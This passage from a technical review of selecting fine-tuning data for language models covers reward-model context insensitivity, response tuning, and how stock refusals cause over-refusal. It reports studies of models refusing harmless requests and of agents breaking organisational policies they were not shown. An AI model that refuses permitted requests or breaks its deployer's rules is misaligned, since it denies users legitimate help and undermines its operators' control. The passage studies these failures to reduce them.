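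The analogy has two weak points. In CIFAR-100, the lost classes were hard but no rarer than the others, whereas a context can be rare and still easy to learn. Also, every image has a class label, which DRoP needs to set its quotas, while an ordinary prompt has no label for its context. FairDeDup similarly requires users to list the concepts to protect. Vysogorets and colleagues extended DRoP to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, but the quotas relied on labels for the backgrounds.

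*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection without such labels on ten classification datasets, eight of images and two of text. Each dataset has a cue, like the background in Waterbirds, that points to the wrong label in some groups. This setup is closer to the problem of hidden contexts. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data.

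| Selection | Waterbirds (images) | CivilComments (text) | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 77.4 | 60.5 |
| Random, with equal groups | 83.3 | 72.0 | 57.6 |
| Highest EL2N | 74.6 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Lowest EL2N | 30.2 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| Farthest from cluster centres | 50.9 | 77.8 | 55.2 |

On Waterbirds, the results resemble DRoP's. Choosing difficult images helped the worst group, choosing easy ones hurt it badly, and equal groups helped most. On the two text datasets, difficult examples did much worse than random ones, and even equal groups did slightly worse. CivilComments, in which a model recognises toxic online comments, is the closest of the ten to a safety task. Its results give little reason to expect the image findings to hold for language, although classifying a comment is very different from writing a response.

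Scores based on embeddings were less likely to worsen a dataset's bias, mostly because they carried little information about the groups. On CivilComments, one such score was no better than chance at picking out comments where the cue misleads (average precision 37.3%, against 38.2% for chance), so a developer using it wouldn't systematically keep or discard those comments.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that a less biased subset doesn't guarantee a better model. On two image datasets, they compared subsets with equal numbers from each group. Models trained on the hardest examples from each group did no better than models trained on random ones, and sometimes did worse. A quota for each context could fail in the same way if a developer filled it only with the most unusual cases.

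### Random selection as a baseline

Random selection needs no scores, and on average it preserves each context's share of the data. But it breaks up contrast pairs. If a pool has 500 pairs and the developer keeps 10% of the examples at random, about 5 pairs will survive whole, and another 90 will lose one half. A context with only 20 examples has about a 12% chance of losing all of them.

Random selection is hard to beat on general benchmarks, and work from 2025 and 2026 has made this clearer for language models. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) adapted five difficulty scores to fine-tuning and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Random selection was consistently competitive and often best. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored reasoning examples by their structure instead. Training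 on the top-scoring quarter gave an average of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random quarter, although the researchers had predicted a gain of more than 2 points. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), taking half the examples from the top scorers and half at random gave better results than taking only the top scorers in three of five instruction-tuning setups.

Pandia and colleagues attribute the strong performance of random selection to its coverage of the pool. They clustered the examples by embedding and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters differed from the pool's. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90, and random subsets always differed least. The correlation doesn't prove that better coverage caused the higher accuracy, so they also tested a method that divides the pool into as many clusters as the subset has examples and picks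 one example at random from each.

On the question sets, this method roughly matched random selection. It did better on a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, a fine-tuning mixture covering many subjects. Across three benchmarks and five subset sizes, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6 on the knowledge test MMLU, against 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for the full sample. But on the programming test HumanEval, again with 5% of the data, it scored 31.8 against 36.5.

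Taking one example from each cluster gives small clusters more weight than random selection does, which could protect rare contexts that form their own clusters. It could also bring back the problem of collapsing refusals. If 30 copies of a stock refusal formed one cluster, the method would keep one copy, while a random 10% sample would include about three. Pandia and colleagues did not measure refusals.

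Other recent work also favours variety. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool to cover a hierarchy of concepts learned from the data, and got the best average score of the methods they compared. In speech recognition, *Whispering Wisely* (2026) reports that k-center selection often beat random selection. A k-center subset of 2,000 Hebrew recordings contained 13,436 different words, compared with about 8,255 in random subsets, though longer recordings could explain part of the difference.

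### Selecting by how much answers diverge

Answer Divergence-Guided Selection (ADG) combines coverage with a new measure of difficulty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, had a model answer each prompt five times, with a setting that makes its answers more varied, and scaled each answer's embedding to length 1. The score is

$$s(x) = (1 - \lambda)\,D(x) + \lambda\,I(x)$$

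$D$ measures how widely the answers spread, as their average squared distance from their mean. $I$ is the share of that spread lying outside its main direction, so it is 0 when all the answers lie along one line. The best results came with $\lambda = 0.4$. To keep the subset varied, ADG sorts the prompts into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring ones from each, in proportion to the cluster's size.

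Li and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and tested two models on reasoning, knowledge and programming. ADG had the best average in all six combinations of pool and model. With Llama 3 8B and a pool of 52,000 examples, it scored 50.85, compared with 46.06 for random selection and 47.15 for the whole pool.

However, the gain depended heavily on the settings. Using only $D$ gave 43.75 and using only $I$ gave 43.88, both below random selection. With 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the score was about 46, roughly the same as random selection. A developer with a different pool might have to search for good settings again.

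ADG's score depends only on the prompt and the model, not on the response in the dataset. If a model always gave directions for finding a former partner's phone, its five answers would be alike and the prompt would score low. ADG would then tend to leave out the prompt, along with the refusal in the dataset that could correct the model. Dynamic uncertainty can similarly discard a class that a model never learns.

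The score can also be modest when the model refuses a prompt in some answers and complies in others. Suppose three answers give the same directions, with embedding $(1, 0)$, and two are the same refusal, with embedding $(0, 1)$. Then $D = 0.48$, but $I = 0$ because the two kinds of answer lie along one line, and the score is 0.29. Five completely unrelated answers would score 0.78. ADG could therefore rank an open-ended request for a story above a stalker's request that the model sometimes helps with and sometimes refuses. Real answers would vary more than these, and the clusters limit how often unrelated prompts are ranked directly against each other. The main tests don't measure refusals, so they can't show how often ADG passes over such prompts.

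## Scoring quality with a reward model

Scores for variety and difficulty don't measure whether a response is good. To measure that, many developers score responses with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring ones. Unlike *REAL*, a reward model receives the prompt, but its score can still be context-insensitive, meaning that it changes little when the prompt changes.

### Why a reward model can neglect the prompt

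Developers usually train a reward model $r$ on preference pairs, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The reward model's loss falls as it scores the preferred response further above the rejected one, whatever the gap is based on. Most pairs of responses appear only once in a dataset, so the model can widen the gap in every pair without using the prompt, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*.

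Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so both are on topic. The model never has to learn that a bread recipe is a bad answer to a question about tax, and any feature that is more common among preferred responses will help it identify them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, give the example of a dataset in which the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs. A model that only counts tokens gets 80% right. If it always scores the longer response 1.39 higher, its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that guesses. In the paper's own training data, the preferred response was longer in about 60% of pairs.

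Some cues are harder to spot than length. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram in which two things can influence the preference label. The contextual signal $S$ depends on the prompt and both responses, and captures how much better one response answers the prompt. The context-free artifacts $A$ depend only on the responses, and include length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". A good reward model would predict the label from $S$ alone, but ordinary training data can't always separate the two influences. If the better response is also the longer one in every pair, a model that uses length fits the labels as well as one that uses quality.

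In the diagram, everything that doesn't depend on the prompt is to be removed, which is too broad because some of it matters for safety. For example, a reward model should give the advice about the potato in the exhaust pipe a low score after almost any prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a signal such as safety can properly affect the label without depending on the prompt.

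### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Their fix adds new comparisons built from the existing data. For each prompt, the program picks two other examples at random and takes both responses from each. With its own two responses, the prompt has six, which make 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, and the program labels the other 14 by a simple rule.

| Responses compared | New pairs per prompt | Label |
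|---|---|---|
| One of the prompt's own and one borrowed | 8 | The prompt's own response wins |
| Two borrowed | 6 | Tie |

A long, well-formatted response now wins after its own prompt and loses after a different one, so length and format no longer predict the winner in these pairs and the model has to use the prompt. The method also works on artifacts that nobody has listed. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method that penalises a reward model for carrying information about a particular bias, such as length, format or flattery, which the developer has to name first.

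Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then added new pairs. Most of the new pairs were too easy for the model to learn much from, so the researchers ran the ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.54% to 65.57%) and safety (78.54% to 83.90%), while reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

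Chat models trained on the new reward model's choices improved too. After DPO, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31, and the average length of responses on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the tied pairs made little difference (8.44 on MT-Bench), so most of the benefit probably came from comparing a prompt's own responses with borrowed ones.

The safety gain did not carry over to a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, whose safety accuracy was 72.70% before the repair and 72.71% after it.

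### Relevance and safety

Comparisons with borrowed responses mostly teach a reward model whether a response fits its prompt. Directions for finding a phone fit the former-partner prompt as well as a refusal does, and both fit it better than a bread recipe does. Only the original pair, with its human label, can teach the model that the refusal is better.

Some of the new labels even favour the worse response. Suppose the former-partner prompt has a refusal as its preferred response and directions as its rejected one, and the program borrows a stock refusal from a request about explosives. The rule labels the directions as better than the borrowed refusal, although "I can't help with that" suits both requests. If the program borrows both a refusal and a dangerous answer from the explosives example, it labels them a tie, although the refusal is better. Liu, Xiong and colleagues recognise both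 errors and suggest filtering the new pairs with a safety model or with feedback from another AI model, but they did not test either remedy.

A later method measures relevance directly and has the same problem. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder trained to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from a representation of the response. A small reconstruction error means that the response reflects what the prompt asked for. On 300 preference pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the decoder ranked the preferred response above a rewrite in a different style up to 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at ranking the preferred response above the rejected one.

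Adding the reconstruction error to reward-model training still raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. However, Lu and colleagues had to make an exception for safety data, because a correct refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that addresses the request. The method therefore ignores the error whenever the preferred response looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

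Labels that take account of harm in the prompt avoid this problem. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from real conversations and uses a language model to check refusals. The checker counts a refusal as correct if the query was harmful or sensitive, and as a false refusal if the query was harmless, so two identical refusals can get opposite labels.

### Separating the prompt-free part of a reward

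Mao and colleagues write the reward as the sum of a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward, which also depends on the prompt. They work with the difference in reward between two responses, because it determines which one is preferred.

Averaging each response's reward over many prompts is the obvious way to find the prompt-free part, but a few extreme values can distort the average. In the paper's example, the first response gets a reward of 1,000,000 for 0.1% of prompts and 0 for the rest, while the second gets 0 for that 0.1% and 1 for the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better for 99.9% of prompts.

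They therefore average preferences instead of rewards. If $\Delta r(x)$ is the gap between two responses after prompt $x$, the prompt-free gap is the number $\Delta r_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

After subtracting this number, the model favors neither response on average over prompts. The remainder, $\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2$, is the prompt-related gap. The left side of the equation falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a program can solve for $\Delta r_2$ by bisection, without training a second model.

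When two prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is the average of their gaps. Suppose a reward model scores directions above a refusal by 3 after the lost-phone prompt and by 1 after the former-partner prompt. The prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are 1 and −1. The change of purpose narrows the gap, but the model's general preference for directions is stronger, so it still scores directions higher after the former-partner prompt. A model with gaps of 3 and −3 would have a prompt-free gap of 0 and would score the correct response higher both times.

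The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Ideally, each prompt's weight reflects how likely it is to produce both responses. When this likelihood can't be calculated, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among other prompts from the dataset. A random sample would seldom include the former-partner prompt. If the sample contained questions about bread and tax instead, a model that preferred directions after every phone request could have a large prompt-related gap and still fail to distinguish the two phone requests.

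### Ordering the training data

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to choose which pairs a reward model trains on next. At each step, the program calculates the gap (preferred minus rejected) for a sample of pairs. It trains the model on pairs whose gap is below a threshold and returns the others to the pool, where each can be reconsidered a limited number of times. The threshold follows a moving average of the boundary between small and large gaps. A large gap means that the model already favours the preferred response for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and further training on that pair could strengthen the bias.

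The first test used Reddit preference data with a deliberate flaw: 80% of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with the new ordering. Its safety accuracy rose from 36.4% to 45.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Their second test resembles training on contrast pairs. They copied half of the preference pairs, added an instruction to each copied prompt to make the answer as short or as long as possible, and reversed the labels to match. The same two responses then appeared with opposite labels, depending only on the prompt. Ordinary training on this mixture scored 46.4%, compared with 52.0% on the original pairs alone. The new ordering raised the score to 51.6%.

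That recovery does not show that the model learned to follow the added instructions, because RewardBench does not test this. According to Mao and colleagues, the method prioritized the original pairs because the model could easily learn the altered ones from length. The method may have limited the damage by postponing the altered pairs, which are half of each contrast. A developer would not want that for the two phone prompts.

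On ordinary data, the method did better than both standard training and borrowed responses. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, with safety accuracy in brackets. The Gemma results come from Liu, Xiong and colleagues, and the others from Mao and colleagues, who trained on 300,000 pairs from the same collection.

| Base model | Ordinary training | Borrowed responses | Ordered by prompt-free gap |
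|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 80.61 (78.54) | 84.15 (83.90) | Not tested |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 71.01 (72.70) | 72.25 (72.71) | Not tested |
| Llama 3, 8B | 72 (67) | 77 (75) | 82 (81) |
| Mistral, 7B | 66 (60) | 70 (65) | 75 (69) |

Safety accuracy improved in most rows, which suggests that reducing artifacts helps with safety as well as general quality. But RewardBench's safety score combines pairs where a refusal should win with pairs where an answer should win, so the score could rise even if the reward model increasingly favored refusals or answers overall.

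### Comparing scores across prompts

RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring 30% of a whole dataset also compares responses to different prompts, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt wouldn't change the training loss or the ranking of those responses, but it could move all of them into the selected set.

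In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much this matters. Their main dataset had 378 prompts with four responses each, and humans had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 responses with each reward model and selected the 454 with the highest scores. Random selection would give an average human rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Selecting with each of six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33.

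They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. This adjusts for differences between prompts without changing the ranking of responses to the same prompt. The average rating of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 for all six models, and by 0.10 and 0.22 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges. In the worst case, subtraction replaced half of the selected responses, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those removed.

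The loss arose because some prompts in this dataset had better responses than others. The original scores reflected part of that difference, and subtracting the averages removed it.

A second experiment shows that ranking responses well within prompts doesn't guarantee good selection across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with 1.7 billion parameters. Some were trained to predict both each prompt's average rating and the differences between its responses, and others to predict only the differences. The models trained only on differences ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the sets they selected had a lower average rating (3.23 against 3.35). They selected the lower-rated set in all five training runs.

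The quality of the selected data may not matter much for the model trained on it. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained chat models on data selected with either the original scores or the adjusted ones. Each kind won about half of its comparisons with the untrained base model, and the judges were too inconsistent to show whether the two kinds differed.

These experiments measure helpfulness, and subtracting averages could affect safety differently. Suppose the reward model gives directions 5 and a refusal 1 as responses to the lost-phone prompt, and gives a refusal 0 and directions −3 as responses to the former-partner prompt. It ranks both pairs correctly, but selecting the two highest scores would keep both responses to the lost-phone prompt, including the needless refusal, and drop the refusal that the stalker should get. Subtracting each prompt's average changes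 the scores to 2, −2, 1.5 and −1.5, so the two highest scores now go to the right response to each prompt. But if both responses to a prompt were harmful, subtracting their average would raise the score of the less harmful one and might bring it into the training set.

A fixed cut-off is no safer, because the share of responses it keeps can change from one dataset to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their data. For five of the six models, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a related dataset.

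### Preferences that change with the prompt

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models change their preferences to suit the prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to one task, written in different styles, and each response is paired with a prompt that makes it the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for a short, formal response, while a request for teenagers' safety workshop material calls for a long, casual one. A reward model that always preferred the same response would be right for only one of the four prompts.

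The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 69.97% of two-way comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The highest score for picking the best of four responses was 49.27%, where guessing gives 25%. Reward models therefore take the prompt into account to some extent, but they often choose a response that doesn't fit it.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The model with the best two-way accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings in only 57.95% of cases. Scores can therefore change with a prompt's wording as well as its meaning.

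*RMGAP*'s safety category contains only harmless prompts that look risky, and Zhou and Li filtered out standard refusals. The category tests whether a model matches style to the request on sensitive subjects, so a reward model could do well on it without ever preferring a refusal.

### Running a prompt-swap test

A developer can check directly whether a reward model uses the prompt, and whether it uses the part of the prompt that matters for safety. The procedure below adapts Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's substitutions and adds contrast prompts.

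1. Collect pairs of responses whose correct order depends on the prompt, such as directions and a refusal.
2. Score every response after its original prompt, and calculate the standard deviation of those scores.
3. Keep each response fixed and score it again after a rewording of the prompt, an unrelated prompt and a contrast prompt.
4. Divide each change in score by the standard deviation, so that results from different reward models are comparable.
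5. Calculate the gap between the two responses after each prompt, and count how often the contrast prompt reverses their order.

Here is an invented result for one pair, in standard deviations.

| Prompt | Directions | Refusal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find my lost phone | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| The same request, reworded | 1.9 | −1.0 | 2.9 |
| Bake bread | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Find my former partner's phone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

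Rewording the prompt changes the score for the directions by only 0.1, which gives an idea of the noise. The bread prompt lowers it by 3, so the reward model clearly uses the prompt. The former-partner prompt lowers it by 0.5, which is more than noise, but the directions still score 1 higher than the refusal. The reward model therefore penalizes an irrelevant response but still scores an unsafe one above a refusal. If the developer kept every response that scored above 1.2, the training set would include the directions after both phone prompts.

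The developer needs the gap between the two responses' scores as well as the score itself, because a reward model can score every response higher after certain prompts. This shift would look like sensitivity to context in a single response's score, but it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

This also helps explain why published tests seem to disagree. Mao and colleagues found that the score gaps of one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, stayed close to their original values when they substituted random prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured single scores and found that an unrelated prompt lowered them by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations in the six main models, and by more than 3 in five of them. Both results can be true of the same model, because the scores of two responses that become equally irrelevant can fall by the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged.

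A large drop in a reward model's score on an unrelated prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can make finer distinctions. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest drops, at 3.60, but got only 64.66% of *RMGAP*'s two-way comparisons right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had a smaller drop, at 3.16, but got 69.97% right. The contrast prompts are therefore the most informative part of the test, and a developer who used only random prompts could miss the failure in the table.

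The input format can also distort the result. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker that ends a response, the drop in score after an unrelated prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one. A developer who left the marker out by mistake might wrongly conclude that the prompt doesn't affect a reward model's scores.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes the reverse test, which keeps the prompt and rewrites the preferred response with the same content but different formatting, length or tone. The test measures how much the score gap changes and whether the rejected response now scores higher than the preferred one. A good reward model's gap should hardly change in this test, but it should change sign after a contrast prompt.

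## How much a model can recover from responses alone

Selecting data without the prompt would matter less if a model had already learned from pretraining which responses suit which requests. Researchers have tested an extreme version of this idea with response tuning, which deletes the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the responses alone. The resulting models follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. This is the strongest evidence against the worry that ignoring prompts makes a model unsafe.

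### Refusals learned without prompts

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) compares response tuning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In response tuning, the model receives only a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the response, so the loss is $-\log \pi(y)$ instead of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The model receives prompts only when the researchers test it.

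The experiments used four base models, which have had only pretraining, and responses from three instruction datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA). Each training set combined 1,000 of these responses with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues. The experiments then measured how often the models refused harmful requests from four datasets and harmless prompts from XSTest. The table gives the percentage refused by the three larger models after training with 500 refusals.

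| Model and dataset | Harmful, trained with prompts | Harmful, responses only | Harmless, trained with prompts | Harmless, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 92 | 88 | 28 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Dolly | 93 | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIMA | 80 | 72 | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 91 | 62 | 34 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 92 | 71 | 19 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIMA | 77 | 85 | 13 | 29 |
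| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 89 | 49 | 24 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B, Dolly | 87 | 39 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, LIMA | 69 | 41 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 86 | 64 | 19 | 19 |

Response tuning came close to the refusal rates of ordinary fine-tuning on Gemma 2 9B with Alpaca or LIMA, but not on Mistral 7B, so An and colleagues' conclusion that it approaches those rates doesn't hold for every model they tested. Llama 3.1 8B trained on LIMA refused more harmful requests when the prompts were left out of training, but its over-refusal rate also more than doubled. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, refused 45% of harmful requests when trained on Alpaca responses alone and 90% when trained on full prompt-response pairs.

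Response tuning also needs more data. In the same nine combinations, training on 100 refusals with their prompts gave an average refusal rate of 81%, while training on 500 refusals without prompts gave 64%. More refusals didn't always help. For Mistral 7B with LIMA, the rate fell from 60% with 100 refusals to 41% with 500, so results for individual combinations are probably noisy.

Still, the models clearly did not just learn to refuse everything. XSTest is the best test of this because its harmful prompts are small edits of its harmless ones. On average, adding 500 refusals without prompts raised the refusal rate from 40% to 76% on the harmful prompts and from 10% to 19% on the harmless ones.

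### Following instructions without seeing any

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found a similar result for ordinary requests. They trained Llama 2 7B on only the 1,030 responses in LIMA and compared its answers with those of a copy trained on the full prompt-response pairs. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%.

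Some responses begin by restating the request, which might have revealed the prompts to the model. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the LIMA responses do this. After they removed most of the restatements, a second model, OLMo 7B, won 43.3% of comparisons, almost the same as the 43.7% it won with the original responses.

Removing prompts from the training data makes a model worse at following detailed requests. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that a response meets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without fine-tuning, 0.69 after response tuning on Alpaca, and 0.77 after training on full prompt-response pairs. In one example from An and colleagues, the instruction asked for keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put them before the question and used commas. This mistake is minor, but whether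 a request is safe can depend on an equally small detail, such as whose phone the user wants to find.

### What pretraining already supplies

Both groups propose that a model learns which responses fit which requests during pretraining, for example from questions and answers on web forums. A base model still rarely gives a good answer, because it assigns more probability to other text, such as a continuation of the question. Fine-tuning on responses raises the probability of answers in general, and the model's existing knowledge determines which answer it gives to each request.

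Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction. The base Llama 2 7B did so in 80.4% of cases, and the version trained on instruction-response pairs did so in 77.4%. But a response to a random instruction is usually off-topic, so this test, like the comparisons with borrowed responses, measures relevance rather than safety.

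Base models already refuse some harmful requests. The forum post *base llms refuse too* reports that three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports rates of 15% to 48% for models with only pretraining. Some of these refusals may have little to do with harm, because Llama 1's refusals were often statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

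Suppose, as a simplification, that response tuning multiplies the odds of refusing by the same factor $c$ after every prompt, much as a response-only filter does in the training data. If a base model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, then $c = 6$ raises these rates to 80% and about 11%. The model becomes much safer even though it saw no harmful requests in training. But if the base model refuses two requests equally often, say 10% of the time, both rates rise to 40%. Under this assumption, response tuning can only amplify distinctions that the model already makes.

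The XSTest averages fit this only roughly. Training raised the odds of refusal nearly fivefold for harmful prompts and about twofold for harmless ones, so the increase wasn't uniform. One possible reason is that the refusals named the harms they were about.

Pretraining data may already contain requests paired with refusals. Chat transcripts can end up in web data by accident, and some developers add such pairs on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. An and colleagues therefore repeated part of their test on OLMo 7B, whose developers say they included no instruction-tuning data in pretraining. It refused 68% of one set of harmful requests after response tuning, well below the 97% it refused after training on full pairs. Still, leaked dialogues don't seem to fully explain why response-tuned models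 refuse.

### Explanatory and bare refusals

The refusals in these experiments contained part of the missing context. One was a refusal to help with "violent or harmful actions towards animals", from which a model can learn what kind of request to refuse even with the prompt deleted. It could not learn this from a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that". An and colleagues did not test bare refusals, so their results may not apply to training data full of them.

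Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared bare and explanatory refusals, but kept the prompts in training. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the responses to the harmful prompts. An explanation on its own gives the reason the request is dangerous or illegal, without a sentence declining it. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered. Higher is better for the two harmless sets, XSTest and OKTest, and lower is better for the harmful set, MaliciousInstruct.

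| Response to harmful prompts in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 48 | 44 | 2 |
| Refusal, then explanation | 39 | 41 | 2 |
| Explanation, then refusal | 60 | 54 | 4 |
| Refusal in 15 different wordings, then explanation | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
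| First sentence of the explanation only | 74 | 65 | 5 |
| Explanation in general terms | 66 | 60 | 2 |
| Explanation that names the request | 80 | 72 | 5 |

Adding an explanation after a stock refusal did not reduce over-refusal, but removing the stock refusal did, and the same was true of the other three main models. Length can't explain the difference, since a one-sentence explanation worked about as well as the full version. On AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests, all nine versions answered only 2% to 4% of requests.

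Fixed openings seem to cause much of the over-refusal. A model writes its response from left to right, so once it has begun with "I'm sorry, but", it will probably refuse. Kim and Kim found that when models were trained with stock refusals, their first token was far more predictable after harmful prompts, and also after harmless prompts that resembled them. Even "Thank you for asking!" increased over-refusal when it opened every explanation.

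Models can also learn to associate stock refusals with particular words. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added a refusal only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while its results for "drug" stayed at 80%. There were only 50 test questions per word, but the result supports what Röttger and colleagues suspected, that words such as "killing" triggered Llama 2's needless refusals.

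The over-refusal rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Kim and Kim counted evasive answers as refusals. The studies also share two authors and a source of refusals, so they aren't independent. Neither tested bare refusals with the prompts deleted, which would give a model the least to learn from.

Explanations that name the request also give a response-only filter more information. For example, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" identifies the request, while "this kind of behavior is illegal" does not. But a filter that finds refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would miss a response that contains only an explanation.

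### Rules that pretraining can't supply

A model has probably read enough about stalking during pretraining to associate it with harm, but it can't learn an organisation's own rules that way. Suppose a company's assistant may show salaries to the payroll team but not to sales staff. If a developer trained it on salary tables and bare refusals with the prompts deleted, it couldn't learn from them which employees should get which response. A refusal that included "only the payroll team can see salaries" would supply the rule, but many refusals don't state one.

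In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from questions about databases. They added rules on which roles may read which tables and columns, so a model should answer authorised users and refuse everyone else. Fine-tuning models on this task balanced safety and usefulness better than prompting them or adding a separate checking step. A model can therefore learn such rules from examples, but only if the examples show who is asking.

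Recent models also break rules that nobody has told them about. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), AI agents that weren't shown an organisation's policies violated them in 286 of 300 risky cases (95.3%). Putting the policies in the prompt reduced this to 122 (40.7%), but models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 15 of 60 cases, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51 of 60. These agents had a lot of further training after pretraining, so a base model is unlikely to do better without being told the policies.

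Real requests often involve several such rules at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Errors were about three times as common in those cases as in single-policy cases. A training set for such a chatbot needs examples of how the rules combine, and two of those examples might differ only in the user's role or purpose.

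### Deleting prompts and selecting without them

Response tuning trains on every response without its prompt, while response-only selection removes some examples and trains on the rest with their prompts. Results for one therefore don't carry over directly to the other.

In one respect, selection is less harmful, because the refusals it keeps still have their prompts. An and colleagues found that cutting the number of refusals paired with prompts from 500 to 100 lowered the average refusal rate only from 86% to 81%. A filter that dropped four fifths of the refusals at random might therefore do little damage if enough remained. The experiment doesn't cover cases where only 20 stock refusals remain, or where a filter systematically removes refusals of one kind of request.

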